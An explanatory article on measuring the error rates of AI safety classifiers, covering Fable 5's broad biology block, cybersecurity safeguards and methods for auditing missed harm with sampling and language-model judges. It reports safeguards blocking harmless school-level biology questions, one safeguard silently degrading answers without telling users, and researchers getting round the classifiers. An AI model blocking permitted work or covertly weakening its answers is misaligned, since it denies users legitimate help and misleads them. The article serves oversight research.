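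The ceiling applies only to the group and the unit that the flag rate describes. If 3% of Fable 5 sessions concerned biology and every one of them triggered a fallback, they would add only three percentage points to the overall rate, and Anthropic could still truthfully report a rate under 5%.

### Flag rates in a two-stage system

In the shadow deployment, the activation probe checked every exchange and sent about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier. Per million queries, that is about 55,000 escalations, of which the stronger classifier flagged about 500 and cleared more than 99%. The 5.5% is therefore not the share of users blocked, and is about 110 times the final flag rate.

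The two stages can reduce false alarms because a harmless exchange has to look suspicious twice. Their misses add up, though. If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, the system catches

0.95 × 0.95 = 90%

A weak first stage also limits how much the second can catch in a particular group. If the probe escalates only half of the harmful exchanges in some language, the system can catch at most half of them, however good the second stage is. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set a low threshold when they built a version with a small language model as the first stage, so that it flagged the vast majority of their known harmful examples. This sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

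Developers also use the first stage for different purposes. Cunningham and colleagues designed theirs to pick out suspicious exchanges. They report that OpenAI uses a fast topic filter, which in one system decides only whether the content relates to biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, describes a similar probe that escalates any traffic it identifies as related to cybersecurity. The escalation rate of a topic filter depends mostly on what users talk about, so the rate for a cybersecurity filter would rise if more programmers joined the service, even if none of them intended harm.

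### The block on biology

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The company chose a much wider block for Fable 5. According to the launch post, the system would fall back in response to "most" biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later described the block as covering almost all biology queries.

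Anthropic gives several reasons. It was worried that well-resourced groups could use the model for dangerous research, and its own tests suggested that the model could now help them. In one test, models of this class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did. Harmful and beneficial requests in biology can also look identical. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and the developers of the blood pressure drug captopril started from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic expects skilled attackers to exploit this by presenting dangerous work as ordinary research.

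Anthropic's central argument is that a narrower classifier it trusted would have taken weeks or months longer to build, and that it would have held the model back from everyone until then. By this reasoning, biologists lost little from the broad block, because they would not have had Fable 5 during that time anyway, while programmers and lawyers gained a better model. In terms of the formula Hu uses to weigh errors, Anthropic was assuming that one missed request for help with a weapon is vastly worse than a false alarm. The argument holds only if no narrower classifier was already safe enough, and Anthropic has not published error rates that would let outsiders check this.

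Users complained within hours. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said standard cancer terminology was enough to trigger the safeguards, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. In early July, NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* collected similar reports from X about questions on mitochondria and open problems in cancer research. The notice users saw described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now". These complaints are good evidence that the system blocked school-level questions, but they can't show how often, since people rarely post screenshots of normal answers.

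Complaints also cover only the interventions that users notice. IlSoftware.it reports that another of Fable 5's safeguards limited help with building advanced AI systems by giving worse answers, without warning users or visibly switching to another model. After protests, Anthropic said it would show users when this safeguard was active. A count of fallbacks may leave out such interventions.

Whether the blocked questions were false positives depends on the definition. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and calls this a safety margin. The August post counts blocks inside that margin as false positives. The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", which could exclude every deliberate block. Under that definition, a question about mitochondria that was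 flagged in June might not have been a false positive.

### The August update

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. The company had rewritten the policy to describe permitted uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised policy. In the company's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results and help students, but it still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5.

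Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could serve harmful ends, but it gives no sensitivity figure. The 85% drop in flags doesn't show how many harmful queries the new classifier catches. Suppose users send 10,000 biology queries, of which 50 are harmful, and the launch classifier flags 9,500, including all 50. Two updates with very different sensitivities could each cut those flags by 85%.

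| | Launch | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged queries | 9,500 | 1,425 | 1,425 |
| Harmful queries flagged | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 95.0% | 13.8% | 14.3% |

Update A is a large improvement and Update B would be disastrous, but users would notice almost no difference between them. Anthropic's check makes an update like B very unlikely. Still, "generally" could describe a sensitivity of 99% or 80%, and that difference matters because the company considers a single miss in this field potentially catastrophic.

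Descriptions of what the 85% reduction covers also differ. In August, it referred to all biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch post for the successor model, applies it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both statements can be exactly right only in special cases. Suppose 10 of every 100 fallbacks at launch were on research topics that the new classifier still blocks. An 85% cut in the total would leave 15 fallbacks, so the other 90 would have to fall to 5, a cut of 94%. The August figure would then understate the improvement for harmless questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on "medical or biology questions", without the restriction to elementary and harmless ones.

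An 85% cut is large enough that ordinary users must have noticed it, whichever version is right. The figure doesn't separate the effect of better discrimination between harmless and harmful requests from that of a narrower policy or a higher threshold. Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving towards the harmful end, which on its own would lower false alarms and risk more misses. Anthropic says in the accompanying text that the classifier also got better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

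### Fewer cybersecurity blocks in Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and said that its cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". It also said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. The two figures measure different things, because an intervention can be a correct block. Anthropic attributed the improvement partly to a rule change that lets users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use.

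In July, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four tiers under its old rules, which are public. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) or finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. Finding easier vulnerabilities was in the low-risk tier, which Anthropic wanted to allow in principle but often blocked as part of its safety margin. The benign tier covered debugging and other routine work, and blocking any of it was an error.

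Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks this for compiled programs, because attackers more often have only the compiled version. Fable 5's refusal to look for a very subtle flaw in source code was correct under the earlier policy, but the same refusal by Fable 5.1 would be a false positive.

Suppose Fable 5 intervened 100 times over some period, and Fable 5.1 would intervene 40 times on the same requests.

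| Type of request | Fable 5 blocks | Fable 5.1 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle flaws in source code (newly permitted) | 40 | 0 |
| Requests that both policies prohibit | 20 | 20 |
| Debugging and other benign work | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

Interventions fall by 60%. Under the old policy, false positives fall by 50%, from 40 to 20. Under the new policy, Fable 5's 40 blocks on vulnerability finding also count as false positives, so they fall by 75%, from 80 to 20. The new classifier would also have 40 new misses under the old policy. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 60% drop comes from the policy change, so outsiders can't tell how much the classifier itself improved.

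Anthropic's comparisons with Fable 5 may also use different baselines. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, after researchers at Amazon found a way round its safeguards and the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a retrained classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. *Made with Fable 5.1* compares the new safeguards with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which could mean the retrained version. The system card claims fewer false positives than Fable 5 had "at launch", before the retraining.

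If the retraining had raised interventions from 100 to 130, a 60% cut from 130 would leave 52, which is only 48% below the launch level. Some of the reported gain may therefore reverse a loss from two months earlier. The count per session would also fall if users of the new model finished their work in fewer steps, because their sessions would be shorter.

Even after the change, Fable 5.1's safeguards are more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Anthropic says it kept a wider safety margin because the new model is better at hacking. Its classifiers' error rates therefore differ between models partly by choice, and a user who switches to a stronger model can get more false alarms on the same work. False alarms can also occur outside security work. In Anthropic's own tests, the safeguards interrupted both Fable models on some tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of general computer use, and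 the models scored zero on those tasks.

### Recall and block rates on selected traffic

Unlike the launch posts, the system card reports tests with reference labels. Anthropic measured sensitivity on a set of harmful cybersecurity exchanges from the prohibited and high-risk tiers. The card says Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" this test, meaning they score at or very near the maximum.

This is better evidence about missed harm than any of the flag rates. But a saturated test can no longer show whether one version is better than another, and a classifier that flags all 300 harmful examples in a test could still miss about 1% of similar ones. Sensitivity could be lower in live traffic, where disguised requests and new kinds of attack may be harder to detect than the test examples.

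For vulnerability finding, Anthropic sampled real traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged and had a language model grade the exchanges. It compared block rates for work on compiled programs, which the classifier should block, and on source code, which it should allow. Fable 5.1 blocked less of the permitted work than Fable 5. It also did slightly better than Opus 5, though the card attributes that difference to noise. The safeguards on Sonnet 5, a smaller model, missed some of the prohibited work.

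Anthropic's sample could make sensitivity look too high, because it includes only exchanges that a probe flagged. Suppose the probes miss 20% of prohibited exchanges, and the blocking system, which relies on a similar probe, misses the same ones. If it blocks all the others, the test will show a sensitivity of 100% when the true figure is 80%. The block rate on permitted work may also look too high, because the sample leaves out harmless exchanges that the probes didn't flag and that the classifier would probably have passed.

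A third test measured false alarms on ordinary defensive work, such as secure coding and responding to a break-in. Anthropic took cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model select the sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Of all the published comparisons, this comes closest to a false positive rate for one group of inputs, because every session counted is supposed to be harmless. It also supports the claim that false alarms fell on work that was already permitted, so the policy shift can't explain the entire improvement. However, the language model that selected the sessions can make mistakes, and people who bring security work to Fable 5.1 may ask for different things from those who used the older models.

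Tests of the complete product measure the model and its classifiers together. The launch post for Fable 5 reports that an outside partner sent harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, each as a single message, and the product complied with none. Claude itself refuses many such requests, so this result doesn't measure the classifiers' sensitivity.

### Users who leave and users with special access

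Blocking can change the traffic that a developer later measures. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Suppose 5% of sessions trigger a fallback, and half of those sessions disappear because users move to a competitor. The rate falls to 2.6% (2.5 / 97.5) even though the classifier hasn't changed. The developer can avoid mistaking this drop for an improvement in the classifier by running the old and new classifiers on the same stored exchanges.

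Access programmes can also change false positive rates. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, to scientists and security professionals it has vetted. Blocking a request to design a protein may be correct for an anonymous user but a false positive for a vetted biologist. As professionals move to Mythos, Fable will receive fewer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the false positive rate on Fable should fall. A comparison over time would have to separate the two groups of users.

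### Legal duties and appeals

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services that moderate content automatically to report indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error at least once a year. Small firms are exempt. Very large online platforms, which the European Commission designates individually, must break these indicators down by official EU language. The Act doesn't prescribe sensitivity or specificity, so a company could report one accuracy figure per language, which would reveal little about how much harmful content was missed.

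The Act was designed for services that carry or store what users post. A chatbot's private answers fit those categories poorly, though a chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine. Even then, it would not have to report separately for each language, because that duty applies only to very large online platforms.

Online platforms must also report how many of their moderation decisions they reversed after complaints. Reversals correct errors, but they are a poor measure of the false positive rate. In the earlier example of one million exchanges, 9,990 of the classifier's 10,890 flags (92%) were wrong. If 2% of the wrongly flagged users appealed and all of them won, the operator would reverse about 200 decisions, or 1.8% of its flags. The success rate among appeals would be just as misleading, because it depends on who appeals. A user whose question went to a slightly weaker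 model has little reason to appeal, and someone writing in a language that the appeals staff don't read may not try.

Users have no reason to appeal when a classifier lets a harmful request through, so appeals contain almost no information about missed harm. Anthropic tries to collect those cases through a programme on HackerOne, where security researchers can report ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The company can train on these reports, but the number it receives depends on how hard people look.

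## How audits of live traffic estimate missed harm

To measure how much harm a classifier misses, an operator has to review exchanges that the classifier did not flag. Nearly all of these are harmless, so finding the harmful ones is slow and expensive, and operators may be tempted to review only flagged exchanges.

### What a review of flags can measure

In the example of one million exchanges, the classifier flagged 10,890, of which 900 were harmful. If reviewers label 1,000 randomly chosen flags, they will find about 83 harmful exchanges, for an estimated PPV of 8.3%, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. They can use the same labels to estimate that about 9,990 of all the flags were wrong. Because almost all of the traffic is harmless, they can divide that number by one million to get a false positive rate of 1.0%, plus or minus about 0.02 percentage points.

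The reviewers' labels aren't enough to calculate the classifier's sensitivity, which depends on the total number of harmful exchanges, including the 100 that the classifier missed. The classifier had flagged every harmful exchange the reviewers saw, so their labels alone would put sensitivity at 100%. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which occurs when patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination than patients who test negative.

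In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open-weight language models and scored the responses with an automated judge, StrongREJECT. People then labelled only the more than 6,000 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, because most of the others were refusals or irrelevant. The labels therefore can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed. Against these labels, four other safety classifiers did little better than chance. One, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on one model's responses, depending on the attack.

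One judge had already misclassified every harmless response in this sample as harmful, so the four classifiers would probably do better on an ordinary mix of responses. The labels also can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed. To correct each attack's success rate, the researchers multiply it by the judge's PPV, which removes false alarms but does not add back successes the judge missed.

### Random samples of unflagged traffic

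The 989,110 unflagged exchanges contain 100 harmful ones, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one harmful exchange on average. It would contain none 36% of the time, and the operator would then estimate a sensitivity of 100%. If reviewers found one, they would estimate that the classifier had missed 99, which is close to the actual 100. But that result would be consistent with up to about 470 missed exchanges, so sensitivity could be as low as 66%.

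Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) calculated in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that reviewers would have to label about 96,000 random items to estimate a harmful share of 1 in 1,000 to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence. The share in the example is ten times smaller, so the same formula gives about 950,000 items. Even after a correction for the limited number of exchanges, reviewers would have to label almost half of the unflagged traffic.

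Missed harm is easier to measure when it is more common. Wei and colleagues built a keyword filter for Civil Comments, a set of human comments on news sites. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments. Because 4.1% of the comments it let through were toxic, labeling a random sample of about 2,200 of them would be enough to estimate that share to within a fifth of its value. Wei and colleagues call this share the "false negative rate", but in the terms used here it is one minus the NPV.

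### Sampling more where misses are likely

Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on exchanges that are more likely to be harmful. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed exchanges are among the 20,000 unflagged exchanges with scores closest to the threshold. A random sample of 5,000 from that group would contain about 20 harmful exchanges. The group is four times as large as the sample, so reviewers would estimate that it contains 80 harmful exchanges.

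The other 969,110 exchanges contain the remaining 20 misses. A sample of 5,000 from these will usually contain none, but that doesn't mean there are none. According to the rule of three, if a random sample of n items contains no harmful ones, the harmful share could still be as high as about 3/n. The rule comes from solving

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

for p, which gives the harmful share that would leave a 5% chance of finding nothing. Here 3/5,000 of 969,110 is about 581 missed exchanges. The classifier could therefore have missed anywhere from 80 to 661 exchanges in total, and its sensitivity could be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The true range is slightly wider, because the estimate of 80 has a sampling error too.

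The lower limit of 58% is worse than the 66% from the random sample that contained one miss, even though reviewers labelled 10,000 exchanges both times. This is because only half of the labels now come from the large group, where a few hundred misses could go unnoticed. The estimate itself is more reliable, with a standard error of about 64 missed exchanges instead of 99. To reduce the upper limit on misses in the large group from 581 to 100, reviewers would have to label about 29,000 of its exchanges and find nothing harmful.

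When some exchanges are more likely to enter the sample than others, the analyst has to weight them accordingly. If q_i is the probability that exchange i enters the sample, then

estimated misses = Σ 1 / q_i

where the sum covers the harmful exchanges that reviewers found. Each near-threshold exchange has a one in four chance, so each one found there counts as 4. Each exchange in the large group has a chance of about 1 in 194 and counts as 194. An analyst who forgot the weights would see 20 harmful exchanges in a sample of 10,000, conclude that the classifier had missed almost 2,000 and estimate a sensitivity of 31%.

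Large weights can make the estimate vary sharply between audits. About one audit in ten would include a harmful exchange from the large group, which would lower the estimated sensitivity from 92% to 77% even though the classifier had not changed.

The classifier's own score may also be a poor guide to where its misses are, because it can score some harmful exchanges far below the threshold. A different classifier's score could help find them.

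Pinterest uses this kind of sampling to measure how often its users see posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects posts with probability roughly proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score. Every post has some chance of selection, so the weighted estimate stays essentially unbiased even if the risk score is poor. Compared with sampling by views alone, using the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

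In a simulation, using the risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as with the plain score, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the result. Making the risk score less accurate widened the interval by up to 63% but hardly changed the average estimate.

Wei and colleagues tried a simpler version on Reddit comments from December 2022. They divided the visible comments in each of six forums into eight groups by risk score and labelled 50 comments from each group for personal attacks. They estimate that moderators had removed at most 10% of the attacks in r/politics and at most 84% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits because the researchers had to count every removed comment as an attack.

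The study's confidence intervals seem to be nearly four times too narrow. It reports that 7.0% of visible comments on r/politics were attacks, with an uncertainty of 0.6 points, but its own sample-size calculation implies that 400 labels would leave an uncertainty of about two points. The large difference between the two forums would remain after this correction, but auditors should expect to need more labels than the published intervals suggest.

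### How many harmful exchanges an audit needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends mainly on the number of harmful exchanges it includes. To estimate a sensitivity Se to within d, with 95% confidence, an auditor with a random sample of harmful exchanges needs

n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points requires 139 harmful exchanges. An operator who wants this precision for each combination of 20 languages and 10 harm categories has 200 strata and needs 27,800 harmful exchanges. The example traffic contains only 1,000, an average of five per stratum, so even labelling all one million exchanges would not be enough.

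Detecting a change takes more data than measuring a single rate. Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The number of harmful exchanges needed in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05²

This comes to just over 680, so 690 is a safe target.

Dobi and colleagues make similar calculations for prevalence. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can detect a weekly change equal to 5% to 6.5% of the usual level. The calculation assumes that errors on different days are independent, which they call a best case. They found that in many policy areas, daily swings came less from sampling error than from inconsistent labelling and changes in topic, neither of which more labels would fix.

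### Small groups and many tests

An auditor can combine small strata to get enough harmful exchanges for an estimate, but the combined estimate can hide a failure in one stratum, as in the earlier example of two languages.

Combining several months of labels gives a larger sample without mixing languages. If reviewers label 5,000 exchanges from the large low-scoring group every month, they will find about one harmful exchange in a year. The upper limit on misses in that group then falls from 581 to about 77 a month. The lower limit on sensitivity, which also counts 80 misses a month near the threshold, rises from 58% to about 85%. These figures are averages over the year, so one very bad month could go unnoticed.

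Another option is to pull each small stratum's estimate towards the overall figure. Suppose the classifier caught 6 of 10 harmful exchanges in one language and 90% overall. An analyst who gives the overall figure the weight of 20 extra exchanges would estimate

(6 + 20 × 0.9) / (10 + 20) = 80%

This keeps one or two exchanges from changing the estimate wildly, but it also makes a real failure look milder. Readers also need the raw count of 6 out of 10.

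Testing many strata produces false alarms. With 200 strata and a 5% false alarm rate, about ten would raise an alarm each period even if nothing had changed. A stricter test could limit the chance of any false alarm to 5% across all 200, but it would raise the number of harmful exchanges needed per stratum from 690 to almost 1,800. It usually takes less labeling to treat each alarm as provisional and label a fresh sample in that stratum. If ten strata raise false alarms, on average one will do so again in two periods of retesting.

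### Errors by human reviewers

These calculations assume that the reference labels are correct. Suppose reviewers wrongly label 1 in 1,000 harmless exchanges as harmful. In a random sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges, they would report about ten false misses and the one real miss. The estimated number of misses would rise to about 1,090, and the estimated sensitivity would fall to 45%, half its true value. Correcting this error takes little work, because other reviewers only need to check the eleven apparent misses.

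Harm that reviewers overlook is harder to correct for. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people looked for defects in 80 conversations with an AI system that takes food and drink orders. The first flagged 15 conversations and the second flagged 9, including 8 of the same ones. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect. The second person therefore missed at least six of about 15 defective conversations. The defects were mostly problems with orders, but reviewers who read thousands of harmless exchanges could miss harm in the same way.

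People also disagree more about some kinds of harm than others. When Zaghouani and colleagues compared annotators' labels for Arabic prompts, Cohen's kappa was 0.89 for adult content but 0.72 for harassment. A classifier's measured error rates for harassment may therefore partly reflect disagreement between annotators.

Having several reviewers judge each post reduces errors. On one of Pinterest's policies, three reviewers deciding by majority vote caught 3.3 percentage points more of the violating posts than a single reviewer did, and their false positive rate was 1.9 points lower.

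### Correcting a language-model judge

An operator can get far more labels by using a language model as a judge. Dobi and colleagues report that this made Pinterest's labelling more than ten times cheaper. The judge also makes errors, but an operator that knows the judge's error rates can correct the total for them.

Suppose the judge has sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, and a share π of the items are harmful. The share p that it labels harmful follows the flag-rate formula given earlier:

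p = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

For example, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity labels 3% of items harmful. The correction gives

(0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88 = 1.1%

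In 100,000 items, the judge would label 3,000 harmful. About 1,020 of these labels would be right and 1,980 wrong.

The result depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the specificity were 97.5% instead of 98%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.6%, and at 97% it would be zero. Suppose the operator estimated 98% by testing the judge on 500 harmless items, of which it wrongly flagged ten. The true specificity could then be from about 96.3% to 99.0%, and the true prevalence from zero to 2.3%. When harm is rare, the operator therefore needs to check the judge on many harmless items.

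With too few such labels, the formula can give a negative prevalence. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often language models recommend products that a catalogue doesn't contain. In one dataset, the specificity estimate came from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, sets negative results to zero and includes the uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity in its confidence intervals.

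The correction fails when a judge never flags anything. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the ordering system's automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations, while human reviewers found 23 defects. With p at zero, the formula gives a prevalence of zero or less, whatever the check's error rates are. The check responded only to crashes and failed hard-coded tests, so it did not measure the quality of the conversations.

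Estimating missed harm in unflagged traffic is almost as difficult. The judge in the example would label about 19,870 of the 989,110 unflagged exchanges harmful, and only 90 of these labels would be right. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the judge's specificity would change the estimated number of misses by about 112, more than the true number.

The judge is more useful here for choosing which exchanges people should review. If reviewers labelled 5,000 of the 19,870 exchanges it flagged, they would find about 23 harmful ones, compared with one in a random sample of 10,000. They would still have to sample the exchanges it did not flag, because some of the missed harm would be among them.

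### When the judge's errors differ between groups

The Rogan–Gladen correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new items as on the items used to test it. Suppose the judge's specificity is 98% in English but 95% in another language, and 1.1% of exchanges are harmful in both languages. The judge would label about 6% of exchanges in the other language harmful. A correction based on the English specificity would reduce this only to 4.5%, so harm would seem four times as common in that language as in English.

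This problem appears in the results of *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which tested whether AI agents become less safe when they can use memories of earlier tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged 855 responses written with memory and 855 written without, and a person labelled the same responses. The table also includes *SARSteer* (2025), in which people who didn't know the judge's verdicts labelled 500 responses from models that process audio.

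| Responses judged | Harmful ones missed | Harmless ones labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Audio models | 3 of 186 (2%) | 43 of 314 (14%) |
| Agents without memory | 4 of 83 (5%) | 35 of 772 (5%) |
| Agents with memory | 2 of 177 (1%) | 112 of 678 (17%) |

According to the human labels, memory raised the share of harmful responses from 9.7% to 20.7%, an increase of 11 percentage points. The judge's uncorrected labels show an increase of 20 points, because the judge raised many more false alarms on responses written with memory. Correcting both groups with the error rates from the responses without memory would make the estimate slightly worse, at 22 points.

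*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied the same problem with judges that mark exam answers. Applying the same judge error rates to different models causes an error proportional to 1/J, where J is the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. One judge had a J of 0.18 on biology answers from one model and 0.53 on answers from another. In one comparison, the corrected scores ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Fiedler advises checking J for each model before applying the same correction to them. For a safety audit, this means testing the judge separately in each major language and harm category, and again when the chatbot's model changes.

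A judge can also miss the same harm as the classifier it is checking. Suppose a classifier catches 50 of 100 harmful exchanges, and the judge recognises 90% of those the classifier caught but only 40% of those it missed. The judge would find 45 of the caught exchanges and 20 of the missed ones, so the classifier's sensitivity would appear to be 69% (45 of 65) instead of 50%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives some evidence that classifiers make the same errors. On responses that all the other classifiers got wrong, a classifier's accuracy was typically between 17% and 30%, compared with more than 50% overall. Agreement between several classifiers is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) has no reference labels and measures only consistency, so it can identify unreliable judges but can't show which judge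 is correct.

### How accurate current judges are

The judges in the table above mostly flagged too much, but GPT-5.2 flagged too little when Zaghouani and colleagues used it to judge chatbots' responses to harmful Arabic prompts. It agreed with a human annotator on 77.7% of 242 responses, with a kappa of 0.44. These figures imply that this sample had a much larger share of flagged responses than the full set, where GPT-5.2 flagged only 1.7%, so the operator of a similar system could not assume the same agreement rate on its ordinary traffic.

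Other judges agreed with people more closely. GPT-5-Nano, which supplied the reference labels for Sandoval and Topcu, had a kappa of 0.84 with human labels on one dataset and 0.77 on another.

Dobi and colleagues compared newer models with a single human reviewer on one of Pinterest's policies. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 percentage points more of the violating posts than the reviewer did, but its false positive rate was 3.3 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 points fewer, with a false positive rate 2.7 points lower. If an operator switched from one of these models to the other between two audits, the change in labels could look like a change in the classifier or the traffic.

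### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Instead of correcting the judge's total, an analyst can start from a random sample that people have labelled and use the judge to adjust for luck in that sample. The PPI++ method does this with the formula

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in all traffic − judge's rate in sample)

Suppose people label 12 of 1,000 exchanges harmful (1.2%). The judge labels 3.5% of the same exchanges harmful, but only 3.0% of all traffic. The sample therefore probably contains slightly more harm than usual. The analyst chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the best value is about 0.34, which gives

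1.2% + 0.34 × (3.0% − 3.5%) = 1.03%

The judge's consistent errors largely cancel out because they occur in both the sample and the rest of the traffic. This holds only if the analyst samples at random from the traffic being measured. According to Fiedler, PPI++ was much more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when judges were poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that PPI++ also used the labels more efficiently.

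In this example, the judge's labels reduce the variance of the estimate by about 30%, which has the same effect as collecting 43% more human labels. In the unflagged traffic, where only 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, the same judge would reduce the variance by less than 0.5%. PPI++ can therefore help to measure the overall prevalence of harm, but it can't replace a targeted search for harm the classifier missed.

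### A repeatable audit

A monthly audit can combine two sets of exchanges. A fixed reference set shows whether the classifier treats the same exchanges differently from before, while a fresh sample shows how it handles current traffic. The operator prepares the fixed set once:

1. Write down the policy, the strata, and the smallest fall in sensitivity that would matter.
2. Collect at least 690 harmful exchanges, and at least 139 in each stratum that needs its own figure. Add ordinary harmless exchanges and harmless ones that resemble harm.
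3. Have three people label each exchange, and keep the set out of the classifier's training data.

Then, every month:

4. Run the classifier on the fixed set and record the version of every model involved.
5. Draw a fresh random sample from each of three groups: 1,000 flagged exchanges, 5,000 unflagged ones that look suspicious, and 5,000 from the rest. Save each exchange's probability of selection.
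6. Have people label the fresh sample without seeing the classifier's verdict, which could influence them. Send every apparent miss to two more reviewers.
7. Mix in some exchanges from the fixed set, to check whether reviewers still give the same labels.
8. Calculate weighted error rates with confidence intervals for each stratum, and use the same mix of strata when comparing months.
9. If a rate seems to have changed, check the exchanges with the largest weights and label another sample before acting on it.

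Labelling the fresh sample would take about 183 hours at one minute per exchange. In the million-exchange example, the estimate of sensitivity would still have a standard error of about six percentage points. One month's sample could reveal a large fall in sensitivity but could not reliably detect a fall from 90% to 85%. The fixed set could detect a fall of that size, but only for the kinds of harm it contains.

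Comparing the two sets helps to identify the cause of a change.

| Fixed set | Fresh sample | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls | Sensitivity falls | The classifier, or a model it depends on, has changed |
| No change | Sensitivity falls | Users are sending new or different kinds of harmful request |
| Sensitivity falls | No change | The classifier has changed, but mainly for requests that are now rare |
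| Reviewers label old exchanges differently | Any result | The policy, or the reviewers' reading of it, has changed |

When the policy changes, the operator can relabel the fixed set and some stored samples from earlier months under the new version, then recalculate the old error rates so they can be compared with the new ones. The fixed set also becomes less representative over time, so the operator should add examples of newly discovered kinds of harm. If the operator reports results for the original exchanges separately, those results can still be compared with the first month's.
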